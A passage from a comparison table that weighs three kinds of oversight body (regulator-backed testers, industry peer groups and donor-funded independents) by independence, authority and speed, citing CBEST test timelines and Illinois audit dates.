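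| Independence | The company often chooses and pays, while accreditation and oversight limit the harm | Free of any one company but not of the industry | Free of company fees in some cases, but dependent on donors and continued access |
| Authority | Borrowed from the regulator; weak where testing is voluntary | Depends on peers, insurers and a regulator in the background | Reputation, unless a government adopts their standards |
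| Speed | Slow: 9 to 12 months for a CBEST test, and no compulsory audits in Illinois before 2028 | Quick to share warnings, but slow to build an inspection service | Quick to publish standards, but often slow to get access |
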